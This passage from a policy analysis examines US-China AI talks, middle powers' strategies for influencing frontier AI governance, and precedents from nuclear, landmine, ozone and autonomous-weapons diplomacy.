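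Much of what Bessent wanted from China, including incident warnings and testing before release, was also what the Paris signatories wanted from everyone. The White House had announced the channel more than six weeks before the Call, so the Call did not inspire it. The overlap more likely reflects the July attack, which gave every government the same problem.

The direct talks then ran into the dispute over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and the next day Beijing threatened countermeasures. One of the rules took effect on the day the leaders met. A data centre in a third country that rents computing power to Chinese customers would have to comply, although its government was not part of the dispute or the dialogue.

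APEC officials were discussing AI at the same time. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the senior officials' meetings, said that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI after talks that included its safe deployment and responsible application. They had also discussed the role of data in AI's growth for the first time, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Chen represented the host, so he had an interest in announcing a consensus, and APEC's commitments do not bind its members. But the forum can get both the United States and China to accept a text. When South Korea hosted the summit in 2025, leaders adopted an APEC initiative on AI, mostly about skills, infrastructure and innovation.

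Two days after Chen spoke, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Any consensus in APEC on responsible use therefore did not include common rules.

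On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced the joint guardrails. The announcement is consistent with what he had told APEC, though it seems to contradict it, because in a two-country deal he can refuse any term he dislikes, and no smaller state can vote or propose a stricter one. Global Times reports that he also described the United States and China as the only leading players in AI. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

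The direct talks with China probably did not cause the United States to refuse to join the Paris Call, because the Trump administration had been turning down common rules since the Paris summit of February 2025. But the talks made it easier to stay out. An American official could attend the meeting, sign nothing and still truthfully say that his government was working on the danger with the country that mattered most.

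China also chooses its venues, preferring the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries, and its own organisation, WAICO. Since it has not signed the Paris Call, it can speak in favour of global governance without accepting the outside evaluation the Call describes.

Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, KJZZ reports. This could affect other countries more than the guardrails would. If his government enforces it, it could block the American projects planned for Abu Dhabi and Kazakhstan. The United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica partly for such investment.

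### How did other states shape nuclear arms control?

People who want a larger role for middle powers can point to the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their own missiles directly, in the SALT talks that began in 1969, but other states had much more influence on the treaties that applied to everyone.

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear tests in 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1962 eight countries outside the two military blocs, including Brazil, India, Mexico and Sweden, proposed a compromise on how to monitor a ban. The final negotiations, in Moscow in July 1963, involved only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and took less than two weeks. The three agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, and more than 100 other states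 joined the treaty.

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began the campaign for a non-proliferation treaty in 1958, and the UN General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. Washington and Moscow drafted the central rule, that states without nuclear weapons would not acquire them. Those states then used the wider negotiations to win concessions in return. The 1968 treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology, commits the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament in good faith, and provides for regular conferences to review progress.

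A middle power also rescued the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996 India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. This bypassed India's veto, but it could not oblige any country to ratify the treaty.

AI diplomacy could be divided in a similar way. Washington and Beijing would agree on how to warn each other in a crisis and, eventually, on any limits on their most capable models. A wider group would define what counts as an incident, agree on tests and require every state to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. Each part would be easier to negotiate separately, and failure in one would not have to stop work on the other.

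### Where does the nuclear comparison fail?

Private companies own the leading American AI models, and their staff may discover a dangerous ability before any official does. An American president who promises to report incidents to Beijing therefore first needs a reliable way to find out about them from OpenAI or Anthropic. The SALT negotiators did not have this problem, because the American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and knew roughly how many they had.

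Non-nuclear states also had more to bargain with than most middle powers have in AI talks. Sweden and West Germany, for example, had the industry and scientists to build a bomb, so their promise not to build one was worth a concession. Most middle powers cannot threaten to build a frontier model within a few years, so they have no similar promise to offer.

AI also spreads much more easily than nuclear weapons. By the British institute's measurements, Chinese open-weight models are only months behind closed frontier models at hacking. Even if Washington and Beijing strictly limited their newest models, many other people would still have systems close to last year's frontier. This makes the wider agreements more important than they were in 1963, when a treaty among three governments covered nearly all nuclear tests.

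The United States and China may also be less willing to accept limits than the United States and the Soviet Union were in SALT, when the two sides' arsenals were roughly comparable. Trump claims that America leads China in AI by at least a year, and said in September that he saw no reason to give up that lead. He has also called for nuclear talks among the United States, Russia and China, according to Indian Defense News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026). Chinese commentators reply that China's arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries, so three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic for now. Beijing could make the same argument against a cap on AI that would fix its developers in an inferior position while they are behind.

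The other difficulty is time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, ten years after Aiken's first proposal, and nuclear bombs still worked on the same principles. If negotiators start defining a dangerous AI model today, several newer generations may have replaced it before they finish. A treaty would have to leave the technical thresholds to a body that can revise them quickly, so governments would have to agree in advance to rules they have not seen.

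## Can middle powers change what Washington and Beijing do?

In nuclear arms control, other states mostly influenced treaties that Washington and Moscow already wanted in some form. Getting Washington or Beijing to restrain its AI developers against its will would be much harder. Researchers have proposed that middle powers could try by brokering an agreement, setting conditions on access to their markets and supplies, building a frontier model together, bargaining as the ally of one superpower, or forming a bloc that penalises dangerous development wherever it happens.

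### Brokering an agreement

Brokering requires the fewest resources of these strategies. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, identifies three ways "swing states" gain influence. They delay commitments and hedge, align with a superpower on only some issues, and look for norms that rival systems can both accept. The study argues that because AI is opaque, countries whose institutions several sides trust have an advantage.

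A middle power acting as a broker can change what the United States and China do only if both want something they cannot arrange directly, such as a shared test of AI systems' hacking ability. If Washington does not want limits on its developers, a broker cannot win its agreement by improving the wording. The closest example of such brokering so far is Singapore's 2025 meeting of American and Chinese researchers, which produced a research agenda but no government commitments.

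Brokering costs little money, but a broker has to avoid taking sides. Britain stayed out of the September Call at least partly for this reason. Washington can also make it harder for a broker to stay neutral by warning its partners against rival initiatives, as it did in 2026.

### Conditions on markets and supplies

A large enough group of customers could make a developer pay for safety tests, unless the US government blocked sales to them. Some writers therefore propose using leverage from outside the AI market as well. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe controls several critical points in global supply chains and could use them to deter both the United States and China. To give other middle powers a reason to join, Europe would also offer to work with them on developing new markets and cutting carbon emissions. The economist Wing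 Thye Woo (2025) made a similar case for trade in general, arguing that a partnership of middle powers could grow so large that both superpowers would have to join it or isolate themselves.

Woo's scenario relies partly on Southeast Asian economies growing until 2045, which is far too slow for AI. Europe's existing supply-chain power is more useful, but mainly for deterrence. A government can usually deter a new, easily identified act more readily than it can make a rival stop something already under way. For example, the EU could threaten to withhold a component if Washington again cut Europeans off from a frontier model. Using the same threat to change how OpenAI trains its models would be much harder, because the two sides would argue for months about whether OpenAI had complied.

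When Washington did cut off access in June 2026, Europe did not restrict any supplies in return.

### Building a frontier model together

The most detailed plan for joint development is the Oxford Martin School blueprint of November 2025. Charles Martinet led the drafting, and the 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe. They reason that training a model is a large fixed cost, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. Countries could therefore share the cost of training and each pay for their own use. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff to a few central sites and receive licences to the resulting models.

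One projection puts the cost of a leading training run at $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and the cost of the computers for it at $20.6 billion. Split equally among ten countries, the total comes to about $2.7 billion each. The real bill would be higher, because the projection for training excludes salaries and a developer has to run many experiments and train several models to stay at the frontier. The projection may also be too low. It puts a leading run at about $1.1 billion in 2026, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic had forecast $5–10 billion for that year.

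The countries would also start far behind. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, but according to the blueprint's notes, this depends on continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. That dependence is the plan's biggest weakness, because a government that can cut off a model overnight can also refuse an export licence for chips.

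Middle powers may find researchers more easily than chips. The blueprint reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure includes anyone who grew up in France, for example, and now works in California, so it shows how many might be available if those abroad returned home, rather than how many are available now.

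ECFR suggests starting with joint research on cheaper approaches to AI, and trading access to the EU's gigafactories for access to other middle powers' machines. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to attract money and 30 leading researchers. By December 2026, however, no group of middle powers had built a frontier model together. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an analysis by the British research group Forethought, advises against trying because catching up looks very hard.

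If the project succeeded, a strong model would give its owners a say in global rules, according to the blueprint, and a careful approach would attract researchers who dislike secretive companies. But another competitor at the frontier could also give Washington and Beijing one more reason to hurry. The partners would be more persuasive if they held back their own model at the thresholds they wanted others to respect, even when that meant falling behind.

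### Siding with one superpower

Forethought recommends that democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, help the United States. It thinks American companies are the most likely to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost all economically useful work. But China might develop it first, so Washington needs its allies' help, which lets them bargain over the terms.

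Chatham House thinks the United Arab Emirates did this well. The country gave up hopes of full technological independence and used its capital and energy to get access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. The deal shows that an ally can gain access, but not that it can persuade Washington to show restraint, because the Emirates mainly wanted chips and investment. The Emirates could lose even that access if Donald Trump carries out his threat to keep American companies' data centres in the United States.

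In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues call this strategy a "Vassal's Wager". The ally needs its patron to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war on the way, and afterwards respect the ally's sovereignty. If each of these had an independent 70% chance, all four would happen only about 24% of the time. The 70% is invented, but an ally that trusts Washington could still find the gamble a bad one because all four conditions must hold.

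### A bloc against superintelligence

Amadori and colleagues want middle powers to stop the race to superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty for this that does not assume either superpower will cooperate at first.

Members of the treaty would accept checks on their own AI research. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The treaty would list forbidden kinds of research, with a penalty for each. Penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so that none faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases, members could treat forbidden research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

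The treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, early signatories could show their support without giving up much. As the bloc grew, staying outside would become a greater disadvantage. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to join too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause must go against a state's own interests.

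Amadori and colleagues take their checks from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The proposal starts with the United States and China because, it argues, together they could bring in other developers or suppress their work. Its premise is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Anyone who accepts that estimate will consider the harm from an embargo small by comparison, but most governments have given no sign that they accept it.

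The 20% threshold could be met in theory. The 20 countries that signed the September Call had roughly 15% of world GDP and 6% of world population in 2024. Adding the rest of the EU would raise those shares to about 25% and 10%. Adding India alone would then raise the population share above 20%, but India belongs to Pax Silica and prefers light regulation. Joining this treaty would also be a much bigger commitment than signing the Call, which contains no trade measures.

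The treaty would hurt its members well before it hurt anyone else. Restrictions on American AI services would affect members' hospitals, banks and software companies. Washington could respond by imposing tariffs, stopping chip exports or reducing military support, and it could privately offer to exempt any member that left the treaty from these measures. A heavy penalty for leaving would make such offers less tempting, but it would also discourage countries from joining.

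Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that timing is a further problem. Once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, it may accept complete isolation for a chance at total victory. The bloc therefore has to act early, when the danger is least obvious and the sacrifice is hardest to explain to voters. If it waits, it can rely only on the treaty's self-defence clause. Few governments would accept that training a model is an armed attack, and using force against a nuclear power could start the war that the treaty is partly meant to prevent.

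### Why sceptics expect little

The Carnegie Endowment, which is sympathetic to middle powers, warns that their interests and values differ too much for a steady common front, and that both superpowers may obstruct them. It also recalls that when G20 leaders began meeting in 2008, some people hoped middle powers would form coalitions on one issue after another. American dominance and divisions between rich and poor countries mostly prevented this.

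Several events in November 2026 support the sceptics. A week after the Paris Call, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that officials from Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the Emirates had signed a declaration with the United States to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates had also signed the September Call, and the two texts do not conflict. But Washington can evidently gather many of the same governments behind its own priorities.

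Dependence on the United States for security can also push AI off the agenda. According to Global Times' *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for a summit largely about AI but spent it mainly on Ukraine, because American envoys had met Volodymyr Zelensky the day before. The article is an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making Europe look weak. Even so, the priority is easy to understand, because a government that needs American help to end a war nearby will hesitate to start a dispute over model testing.

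Finally, the sceptics argue that middle powers cannot force either superpower to do anything, because they have little to trade and their supply-chain threats work slowly.

Those who expect more from middle powers reply that these countries do not need to agree on everything. Carnegie thinks they can advance cooperation by forming small groups around a single issue, if the members share an objective and fund the work. Campaigns on landmines and the ozone layer are the usual evidence for this, and the talks on military AI are a more recent test.

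### The landmine treaty

In May 1996, governments tightened the rules on landmines in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the convention works by consensus and they could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every state that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria drafted the text, and Norway hosted the final negotiations, where a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for South Korea. The others refused, and 122 states signed without it. China and Russia have not joined either.

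Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost ended. The treaty also seems to have influenced American policy for a time. Barack Obama limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014. Donald Trump dropped the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

Governments could easily copy the landmine treaty's procedure for AI. A group of them could leave a deadlocked forum, write a firm text and refuse to weaken it for a country that might not sign anyway. But the treaty's results would be harder to repeat. Its members gave up weapons they owned and cleared mines from their own land, which saved lives whether or not the United States joined. A ban on dangerous frontier models would restrain almost nobody if the only countries that joined had no such models.

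The treaty has also lost Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which withdrew in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia. Finland launched the September Call eight months after its withdrawal took effect. A government can sincerely support limits on a dangerous technology, whether mines or AI, and still abandon them when it feels threatened.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its negotiators worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined, so they required members to stop buying the chemicals from those countries and later to stop selling to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and its export markets.

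The trade rules are a common explanation for why South Korea, a growing exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty.

Amadori and colleagues rely on much the same mechanism, but their bloc would start from a weaker position. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when its members accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. The United States, a leading producer, was among its strongest supporters, and the American company DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. The members therefore controlled most of the market that outsiders wanted to enter. If middle powers formed a bloc on AI, the outsiders would have the best models, and the members would be cutting themselves off from those models.

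Verification was also easier than it would be for AI, because scientists can measure CFCs in the air, while a forbidden training run leaves no similar trace. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in one CFC, and they later linked much of it to eastern China.

The fund may be the more useful precedent for AI. China and India joined after other countries offered to share the cost, and developing countries might want a similar bargain before they accept limits on open-weight models. But the United States and other countries also applied trade pressure, so money alone may not have been enough.

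### What did the two powers sign on military AI?

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of meetings on responsible military AI in 2023. Unlike the landmine campaigners, they tried to keep the major powers involved.

| Meeting | Text | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A blueprint for action | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
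| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign |

All three texts are non-binding. The A Coruña signatories affirmed that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons. They also supported clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. They would share information about national oversight where consistent with national security, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

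Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but fears being the only one to accept them. Delegates also mentioned strained relations between the United States and Europe.

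The two powers dropped out as the texts became more specific, which suggests that they accepted the first one because it required so little of them. But the American government also changed between Seoul and A Coruña, and the new administration was refusing common rules on civilian AI as well, so three meetings are too few to tell the two explanations apart. The hosts got a more detailed text by continuing without the superpowers, but they lost the support of many other governments too.

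### The votes on autonomous weapons

Smaller states have easily won several UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross understands the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument on such weapons. Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the supporters pursued the issue in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had failed to ban landmines.

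Its 128 members met in Geneva from 16 November. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). Delegates announced a compromise at about 4:30 on the Saturday morning. Government experts will have two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, but any single country can still block the result.

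Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement because a binding agreement remained possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

Some middle powers were more cautious than China in this dispute. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all preferred a non-binding agreement, while China was open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a report from The Guardian. Those six countries make AI weapons. Germany and Turkey had signed the September Call two months earlier, and France had signed the Paris Call that month. Their support for testing civilian models put little burden on their own industries, and they became more cautious when the rules would have applied to weapons they make.

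American delegates also told the conference that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons when they met in Shenzhen that week, though Washington was still reluctant to accept a binding treaty. The conversation was private and produced no agreed text, so smaller states could not respond to it.

Supporters of a ban could now leave the forum, as landmine campaigners did in 1996 and opponents of cluster munitions did before their 2008 treaty. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of binding rules and only about a dozen against, including Israel, Russia and the United States.

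Without the major military powers, a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably achieve more than one on frontier models. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Alabama Public Radio that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even to make. Most of the 130 states could therefore own them within a few years, and would be giving something up by signing. They could also refuse to buy the weapons and prosecute people who sell them, which would leave American and Russian manufacturers with fewer customers.
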